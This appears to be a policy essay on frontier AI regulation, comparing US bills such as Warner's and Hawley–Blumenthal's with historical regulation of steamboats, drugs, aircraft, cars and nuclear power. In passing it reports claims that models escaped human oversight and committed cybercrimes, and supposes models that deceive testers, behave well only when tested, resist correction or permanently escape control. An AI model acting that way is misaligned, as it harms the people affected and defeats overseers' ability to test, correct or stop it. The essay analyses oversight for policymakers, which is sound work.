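# Weighing the burden of strict AI regulation against the risk of losing oversight of AI

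## The choice policymakers face

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent harm, but every rule also has drawbacks. The debate is sharpest over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Strict rules on those companies take up money and time and deprive people of benefits they would otherwise have enjoyed. Weak rules may leave governments unable to see what the companies are building, or leave people unable to correct or stop the AI systems. Policymakers have to weigh these burdens and risks without knowing either well.

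The United States Senate had to make that judgment on September 29, 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, as Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill would create a safety board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release so that government staff could test it. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed.

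Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) recorded both sides' reasons. Cruz said he shared the concern about AI safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. He thought Warner's version gave too much authority to the board and the department. He wanted independent judges to have a role and federal standards to deal with differing state laws. He also described AI as a race with China. Warner replied that his bill was as pared down as possible. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor from Hawaii, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves voluntarily.

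A senator in that position can make two mistakes. The first is to support a rule that is too strict for the danger. If a new model is harmless, a 45-day wait prevents no harm and delays the model's benefits, unless the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway. Delay is one part of the regulatory burden, which means everything people spend or lose because of a rule: compliance spending, products that nobody makes, firms that never enter the market, and the regulator's own budget. Developers bear this burden first, but much of it falls on customers, taxpayers, and people who never learn that they would have gained from a product that was never made. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had this mistake in mind when he said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", a remark that Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol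 Hill*.

The rule can also be too light, in which case the loss falls largely on outsiders who had no say in the release, such as the owners of a website or public system that an AI agent breaks into. The developer bears only the part of the loss that reaches it through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Schatz's question was about the gap between that part and the whole loss. Developers can also lose from light rules if a disaster leads an unprepared government to regulate in a hurry.

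On the day Warner's bill was blocked, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories included heads of firms that the bill would have bound. Top-down regulation differs from such a pledge because a government sets and enforces the rules. It also differs from industry standards, which companies adopt by choice, and from liability, which makes a company pay after it has done harm.

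### Oversight and control

Supporters of bills like Warner's usually use "oversight" and "control" of AI interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use the two terms and found much confusion. They propose distinguishing them by time and level. Control is operational and covers the technical and managerial measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. For example, a fuel-injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Examples include accident reports and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system before release to find its weak points.

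Oversight that aims at prevention depends on control. When red-teamers find a weakness, somebody still has to fix or restrict the system to prevent harm.

For legislators, it is more useful to define oversight slightly more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, as the ability of people or public bodies to see what an AI system or its developer is doing and to have it corrected or stopped. Control is the means of correcting or stopping it. An official who orders a shutdown is exercising oversight, but the order has no effect unless an engineer has enough control over the system to carry it out. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control frontier systems, and they cite researchers who think it impossible in principle.

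### Two ways to lose oversight

"Loss of oversight" can mean that public authorities no longer know, or can no longer influence, what developers do. It can also mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In a letter to Senate leaders of September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies raised both problems, writing that lawmakers lack "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" and that some models had recently escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. The signatories campaign for binding rules, so they had reason to present the two problems together. Yet either can occur without the other, since a government may have full access to a developer whose model nobody can switch off, and a secretive company may still have full control of its models.

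A rule can help with one of these problems without affecting the other. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a cut-off known as a compute threshold. The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over, on request, the model's code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

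The bill would fine developers for staying out of the program, but it attaches no penalty to a bad test result. A developer that cooperated could release a model immediately, even if the model had deceived every tester. The ban on release also covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally, although it would still owe the department information about it. The government would thus learn much more about developers, but nobody would gain a new power to stop a system. The bill would address control of dangerous systems only indirectly, by having the department recommend containment measures and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on matters such as licensing.

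States have so far taken a similar approach. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials would still need some knowledge of what the developer is doing to decide when to use that power.

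Other bills try to supply both. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the department renewed it. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers and require incident reports within 72 hours. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observed that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress by December 4, 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go as far as barring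 the release of any advanced model without a license.

### Deciding before the effects are clear

If legislators wait until the danger of a technology is plain, they will have good evidence, but the technology will be hard to control because companies, customers and perhaps the government itself will depend on it. Controlling it is easier at the start, when few people have money or habits tied up in it, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to tell what a rule should forbid. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge.

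Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, describes facing this dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law written then could easily have produced pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, and he now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since his company would have to obey these rules, but a large developer can also absorb costs that would keep a small competitor out.

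*How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by the professors Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, gives an older example of misplaced worry. When steam trains were new, they write, officials feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser still reject the choice between acting blindly and waiting too long, because legislatures have more than one attempt and can amend a rule as they learn. They concede that amending rules is difficult because political agreement is hard to reach and institutions tend to leave rules as they are.

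The option to revise a law later is less reassuring if revision is slow. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition of the models it covers, for instance if 10^26 operations is no longer a sensible threshold, but the new definition takes effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law. This makes updates subject to the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Amodei notes that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms, while Congress can take several years to act. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their bill a year after they introduced it.

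People also tend to misjudge rapid growth while it is under way, which makes the lag worse. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at about 25% a year. But acting quickly doesn't solve the problem if the forecast is wrong. The same essay cites the 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

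Policymakers must decide how to treat a new technology in the meantime, and the precautionary principle offers a family of answers. Its strong form prohibits any action that might endanger health or safety unless whoever wants to take it can prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock point out that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so this rule would stop the most powerful AI for the foreseeable future. They add that the rule ignores any harm the prohibition itself does. The weak form allows a government to act before it has proof of danger, but requires it to consider the downsides of regulating as well as those of failing to regulate. The European Union endorses a version of the weak form, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes it.

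Some scholars defend a stricter reading for catastrophes. An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, then any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could equally be counted as infinite. They add that restraint in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. If both sides are infinite, they can't be compared, so a legislator who wants to weigh them has to use finite estimates.

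The opposite extreme is "permissionless innovation", a phrase that Winter and Bullock associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. On this view, developers should be free to build and release products without permission, while the government enforces existing laws and helps industry write voluntary standards. Supporters argue largely from history that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and that the hands-off treatment of the early internet in the United States worked out well. Winter and Bullock, who favor preparing to regulate before regulating, reply that this position implicitly assumes AI will not become extremely powerful, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without permission.

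Supporters and opponents of the strong precautionary principle disagree about whether developers must prove a system safe or critics must prove it harmful, and about what is allowed until then. The answer depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. Under existing law, courts can punish a fraud or a break-in afterwards and compensate the victim, but they can do little if the harm is an AI system that nobody can switch off.

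### Where the trade-off fails

Some measures can improve safety without slowing innovation much. Winter and Bullock argue that governments can hire experts, secure better information and prepare legal powers with almost no effect on innovation, at a cost mainly to taxpayers. That cost is still part of the regulatory burden, but it may be small compared with the burden of delaying a whole industry. Incident reporting can also require little extra work if the developer has already investigated the failure.

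Other measures burden companies without providing oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person must approve decisions a computer has already made, on terms someone set beforehand. The company pays a salary and loses time, and it satisfies the rule requiring a "human in the loop" on paper, but the person provides only a "veneer" of oversight because the design leaves no room for independent judgment. Human review can work if the design gives the person enough time, understanding and authority to refuse.

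Unclear procedures can similarly waste effort. In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote a letter criticizing the Trump administration's voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. They called the government's conduct unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belong to the opposition, but if they are right, developers face uncertainty from the reviews while Congress learns little from them.

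A legislator can therefore reject rules that add burden without improving oversight, and adopt those that improve it with little burden, before settling the larger argument. The hard cases are rules that might greatly improve oversight but also impose a heavy burden, above all a power to hold back a finished model. To judge these, a decision-maker can start with the history of regulating other technologies, then estimate the burden of strict rules and how likely AI is to escape oversight, in each of the two meanings. After comparing the estimates, they can choose when to act and with which instrument, from disclosure to outright bans, and then account for rival companies and countries that may not follow. They can check their answer against what governments had decided by December 2026.

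## Steamboats, drugs and aircraft: how regulation established control

The United States has brought dangerous technologies under public control before. Steamboat boilers, medicines and airliners caused disasters that alarmed voters, and in each case Congress began with a limited rule and later passed a stronger one. Economists and investigators have measured some of the stronger rules' benefits and drawbacks. Policymakers can use these findings to identify what made inspection work, then ask whether AI regulation could have the same features.

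### Steamboat boilers

By the 1830s steamboats carried much of the trade on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, and their boilers sometimes exploded. In the standard account, published in 1966, the historian John Burke described how a public outcry and a campaign by scientists wore down the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tested his account against new figures for explosions and traffic in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). They cite an estimate of about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

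Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous but not why. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute's team experimented for five years, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

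Congress passed no steamboat safety rules until after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The boat had just picked up passengers from a raft, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. That July, Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. Owners needed an inspector's certificate to get a license and had to have their boilers inspected every six months. Inspectors could not have a financial interest in making engines, but they came only when an owner called them, and the owner paid each inspector $5 a visit. They gave their opinion on whether the boilers were sound, but the Act did not prescribe a test.

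According to Langlois and colleagues, that fee was the inspectors' only income from the work, and their inspections were often careless or fraudulent. Even a thorough inspector could learn almost nothing by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. The Act also relied on punishment after an accident. A negligent crew member could get ten years' hard labor if someone died, and courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 Act on explosions or deaths.

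Seven explosions then killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, and Congress tried again. The new law created a Steamboat Inspection Service with inspectors paid by the government. It limited boilers to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail during the inspection rather than on the river. They could also license engineers and pilots and order changes at any time. Every boat needed an adequate water supply for its boilers and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

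Steamboat explosions on the western rivers averaged about 43 per billion person-miles in 1825–32, according to yearly figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues. The average had already fallen to 8.7 in 1845–52, before the new law took effect, and it fell to 2.3 in 1853–60. To separate the law's effect from the earlier trend, they projected that trend forward. Their model predicts an average of about 6.4 for 1853–60 without the law, nearly three times the actual figure. The gap had narrowed by 1860, when the predicted rate was 3.7 and the actual rate was 2.2.

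Other changes may explain part of the drop. A new pump that kept working while a boat was docked became common just before 1852, as did better gauges and stronger boiler ends. In 1849, the government had also printed 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions. Langlois and colleagues still found a sharper break at 1852 than at the other dates they tried, which favors the law as a cause. But they suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal inspection.

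The burden on steamboat owners seems to have been modest. Passenger traffic on the western rivers grew by 37% between 1852 and 1860, and western owners had asked for inspectors on the public payroll. The 1852 law also helped owners by dropping the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The inspection service also made mistakes. The Treasury introduced the controversial Evans safety guard, which Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, treats as a failure of scientific technology.

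### New drugs

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, made a liquid antibiotic with a poisonous solvent, and 105 people died after taking it, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. Federal law at the time dealt mainly with false labels. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a limited period, the company could sell the drug.

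The 1938 law still let companies give doctors unapproved drugs for experimental use with little supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies, exposed this gap. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* recounts that companies sold it in 46 countries, often for morning sickness, and advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experiments. The alarm helped pass the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962, which gave the FDA control over human trials, removed its review deadline, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the agency weighed the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the harm of delaying life-saving ones and chose to emphasize review before sale.

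American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year (drugs with an active formula never sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked how much of that fall the amendments had caused. He assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, N\*, which depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between that number and the formulas that already exist:

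new drugs in a year = k × (N\* − existing formulas)

Using data for 1948–62, Peltzman estimated k at about two-thirds. The model explained 80% of the variation in that period. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the amendments.

Having fewer new drugs would harm buyers only if the missing ones were useful, so Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus of new drugs, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. He put the loss at $300–400 million a year. He estimated that the amendments saved about $139 million of spending on ineffective drugs under pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed, but only $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing drugs that didn't work. Weaker competition cost buyers about another $50 million. He concluded that the amendments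 had the same overall effect as a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year. He found no firm evidence that the FDA was selectively screening out bad drugs, and thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

Critics of the FDA built on this work and called the slowdown the "drug lag". The libertarian Cato Institute cites an estimate that developing a drug cost $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and has caused deaths ever since by keeping useful drugs from patients. They are right that a test of effectiveness would not detect birth defects, but the 1962 controls on human trials did address how thalidomide had reached American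 patients.

The main weakness in Peltzman's method is that it attributes to regulation everything his model can't explain. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes of the decline in new drugs. For example, chemists might have already found the easy drugs, or safety testing might have become more elaborate as science advanced. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors so badly that the number of new drugs would have fallen even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

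To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that none of the British decline came from regulation, so their estimate of the American law's effect is, if anything, too low. They estimated that the 1962 amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. So Peltzman was right that the burden was heavy but probably wrong to blame the amendments for all of the decline.

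Both estimates reveal little about the burden of a rule that requires only proof of safety. Peltzman compared the amendments with a period when the 1938 law already required companies to show that their drugs were safe, and companies introduced over 40 new drugs a year in that period. His article also left out the effects on drug safety, although he wrote that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs would make the amendments look worse. AI bills like Senator Warner's concern safety, not usefulness. In that respect his bill, which sets a fixed 45-day testing period, is closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 amendments.

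Congress later reduced the delay while still requiring FDA approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA must spend on reviewing applications. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the FDA had used the money to increase its reviewing staff by about 77%. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* found that the average approval time had fallen by about a third by 1996. Part of the earlier delay had therefore come from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the approval standard.

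Faster review may have had drawbacks. Of the drugs that the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.10% later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. GAO found a much larger rise, from 1.56% to 5.34%, between the first and second halves of the later period, but the FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to prove much. The share of the agency's budget that went to other work, such as regulating food, also shrank.

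### Airliners

Aviation went through a similar sequence. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Today the FAA issues a type certificate for each design and an airworthiness certificate for each plane. Investigators outside the FAA look for the cause of every major crash, and the FAA can order all airlines to correct any fault they find.

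Fatal crashes became rare under this system. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes two crashes of a newly certified model as extraordinary after two decades of safety advances. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Investigators later blamed a new software system, which a fault in a single sensor could trigger and which Boeing had not told pilots about.

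The FAA had let Boeing employees do some of its certification work. This saves public money and uses the manufacturer's expertise, but those employees also depend on the company for their jobs. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, concealment and conflicts of interest among the main problems the committee found. The committee's staff called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and said that the industry had captured its regulator. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The staff replied that if it had, the rules were at fault, because the plane had crashed twice in five months.

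After the second crash, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787 because of quality problems. When a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency also capped MAX production at 38 a month. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in 2026. In July 2026, two further versions of the MAX were still waiting for certification, more than nine years after the first. The FAA burdened Boeing more heavily after the crashes than before them.

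The FAA tested Boeing before letting it certify its own planes again. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors checked finished planes in alternating weeks. They reached similar findings, and the FAA restored Boeing's authority in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The comparison is good evidence that Boeing can be trusted to check planes as they leave the factory, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted with design approval, the step that failed before the two crashes.

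### Could inspection work for AI?

The successful rules dealt with a harm that people could see and count. AI has begun to produce evidence of this kind. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, including that of banks and critical infrastructure. Loss of oversight is harder to observe. Unlike an exploding boiler, an AI system that has evaded its developer's control may leave no obvious trace. A government also can't count the problems at a company if it doesn't know what the company is building.

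Inspectors also had a measurable standard, so in 1852 they could test a boiler even though people still disagreed about why boilers exploded. Similarly, testing an AI model could be useful before anyone fully understands how it works. Choosing what to measure is harder for AI, though. Inspectors could learn most of what they needed from one pressure reading, whereas a frontier model can cause harm in many ways and might behave well only during the test. Amodei proposes testing for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated AI research. Testing whether a model can break into a computer should be easier than testing whether it would resist correction. A product can also pass every required test and still have a fatal flaw, as the 737 MAX did.

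Legislators can require access, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would for a model's code and weights. But inspectors also need the skill to interpret what they see, and much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies. Governments may therefore be tempted to let developers certify themselves, as the FAA did with Boeing. User fees could pay for government experts instead. If the government does delegate certification, it can keep some inspectors of its own and compare their findings with the company's without waiting for a disaster.

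The last condition is the power to withhold permission. This power was of little use in 1838, when steamboat inspectors had no test to apply and an owner could buy a certificate from one, so a licensing law for AI would need a sound standard. Proposals to regulate AI like aviation would give the government this power over releases. A release rule fits AI less well than it fits drugs or aircraft, because a model can do damage from its developer's own computers before any customer has it. A mistaken approval is also harder to correct. The FDA can withdraw a drug and the FAA can ground a plane, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

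### When the first failure may be final

In all three cases, people died before Congress acted. Fourteen years passed between the two steamboat laws and 24 between the two drug laws, and legislators used that time to learn from failure. They could do this because each disaster left the country able to pass a better law. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, legislators might not get that chance. Amodei himself thinks that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and that stricter rules may then be necessary. It would be a mistake to wait for the kind of evidence that persuaded Congress in 1838 before regulating such a risk.

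Congress also responded to spectacular accidents rather than to the total number of deaths, so it did not necessarily focus on the greatest danger. Langlois and colleagues note that boiler explosions made steamboats about as deadly per mile as cars were for most of the twentieth century, but that stagecoaches were probably worse.

But early rules can go wrong too. After an explosion in New York harbor killed 13 people in 1824, a House bill proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. Western steamboats depended on those boilers, and low-pressure boilers injured more people in that period. A ban would have crippled river transport and might not have saved lives. An 1832 bill was much better targeted. It would have funded federal inspections and forbidden crews to build up steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler. Congress rejected it and took another 20 years to pass a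 law with much the same requirements. The main difference between the two proposals was that the later one drew on knowledge of how boilers failed, much of which boatmen had gained from accidents.

Regulators can get some of that knowledge in safer ways. The Franklin Institute's engineers deliberately caused explosions in a quarry to study them, and AI developers can similarly provoke dangerous behavior in closed test environments. A government can also learn from harm abroad, as Congress did in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide deformed babies in other countries. A general rule can stop a danger that its authors did not foresee. Congress wrote the 1938 drug law in response to a poisonous solvent, and the law later gave the FDA the power to keep thalidomide off the American market.

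## Cars, nuclear power, gene splicing and encryption: rules that overshot, were relaxed or failed

A general rule can restrict things its drafters did not foresee. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 dealt with steam traction engines, which did heavy work for farms and factories, and thirty years later it applied to the first motor cars. Opponents of strict AI rules often cite it, along with the American treatment of nuclear power and encryption. Each of those policies went wrong differently, while the rules on gene splicing started strict and were loosened without much damage.

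### The red flag

Parliament first regulated road locomotives in 1861, with limits of 12 tons and 10 miles an hour, according to Public Record Office Victoria. In 1865 it cut the speed limit to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine also needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. People feared that the engines would kill someone, scare horses, block narrow lanes and disturb the neighbors at night, all of which soon happened, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. The railways and the horse-drawn trades, which stood to lose business to road engines, also lobbied for the restrictions, according to *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*.

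In the early 1890s a few motor cars began to arrive from France and Germany, and the law treated them as traction engines. Harry Lawson, who had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents, campaigned for a change and stood to profit from it. A new Act took effect on November 14, 1896. It dropped the requirement for a walking attendant and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour, which most local councils promptly cut to 12, according to the Revs Institute. Lawson's club held a run from London to Brighton that day. Many historians say the run celebrated the repeal of the Red Flag Act, but Motor Sport's *Red Flag* says this is untrue.

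People still dispute how much the Act held Britain back. It can have delayed British cars by about a decade at most, because nobody had a practical petrol car to sell until the mid-1880s. It may also have discouraged engineers from developing faster steam carriages before then, but nobody can say what they would have built. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) repeats a claim that the Act stopped British innovation for more than 25 years, which doesn't fit these dates. Kyprianou, on an Open University law blog, calls the Act a crushing blow to the early car industry. The clearest fault in the law is that Parliament wrote it for heavy engines and then took years to exempt light cars.

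In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defense for a small island state, uses this history to criticize rules that make a person review every AI decision before it takes effect. He would keep such review for the few decisions that seriously affect someone. Otherwise he prefers testing before deployment, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system. The comparison is fair for a rule that slows every use of a technology, as the walking attendant did. It is weaker against a 45-day test before release, which delays each model only once.

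### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act covers both civil reactors and the material for bombs, but critics of regulation usually have the reactors in mind. Excluding interest, plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The same article cites a 1980 study that found new regulation had raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

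Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the later increase in more detail. Using government cost records for one standard design, they found that 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They then studied the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They modeled that cost from design drawings and sorted the causes of the increase:

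- About 30% came from safety inspections and quality checks that interrupted work on the site.
- About 30% came from research and development, mainly a new design.
- The remaining 40% or so came from declining performance on the site that no regulator had directly ordered. In one survey of workers, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

The Institute for Progress restates the first figure as at least 30% of the rise in the cost of whole plants, but the figure covers only the containment building, which made up just 3–4% of a plant's cost. For the building itself, 30% probably understates what safety cost. The new design let natural air flow cool the reactor in an emergency, and it needed a steel shell five times as thick. Safety was one of several reasons for that change, so Eash-Gates and colleagues could not determine exactly how much of its cost was due to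 safety. Safety rules may also have slowed workers indirectly by hurting their morale.

The timing of the rules seems to have mattered as much as their strictness. Federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978 (Pielke 2026, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*), and the changes often applied to half-built plants. An engineer can easily plan a hole for a pipe before a beam is installed. Afterward, workers may have to cut the hole on site, or engineers may have to redesign the piping while other crews stand idle. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators imposed new requirements. Reactors under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

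Some of the added rules were necessary. Reactor designers had not considered earthquakes before a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas Fault. Other rules mostly added paperwork. Nuclear plants use the same reinforcing steel as other buildings, but it needs far more testing and documentation. In the second part of his series, Pielke cites a 2010 estimate by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff that quality-assurance rules added 15–25% to construction costs, compared with a risk-based alternative.

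South Korea is the usual example of how the United States could have done better. It settled on a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), whose figures Pielke uses, puts South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, at about $3,500 per kilowatt and a pair begun in 1997 at $1,690. The most recent South Korean reactors in the data cost somewhat more. Pielke concludes that American costs rose because of policy choices.

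Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to “Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors”*, object that the South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and that no independent auditor has checked them. The figures also leave out interest, a serious omission because delay is one of the main ways regulation raises costs. South Korea is the only country in the data whose costs clearly fell in the modern era. Its experience is therefore weak evidence at best that stable rules and a settled design keep costs down. It doesn't show that a country can do without safety rules, because South Korea regulated its reactors too. Koomey and colleagues also warn against blaming Three Mile Island for the American industry's decline, since 40% of canceled American projects ended before the accident.

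When utilities didn't build reactors, they burned more coal and gas. Fossil fuels kill many more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*. Winter and Bullock think removing the regulatory barriers to nuclear power could have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate a much larger loss from the slowdown in reactor building after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, at 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They used satellite data to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, then applied a standard conversion from pollution to life expectancy.

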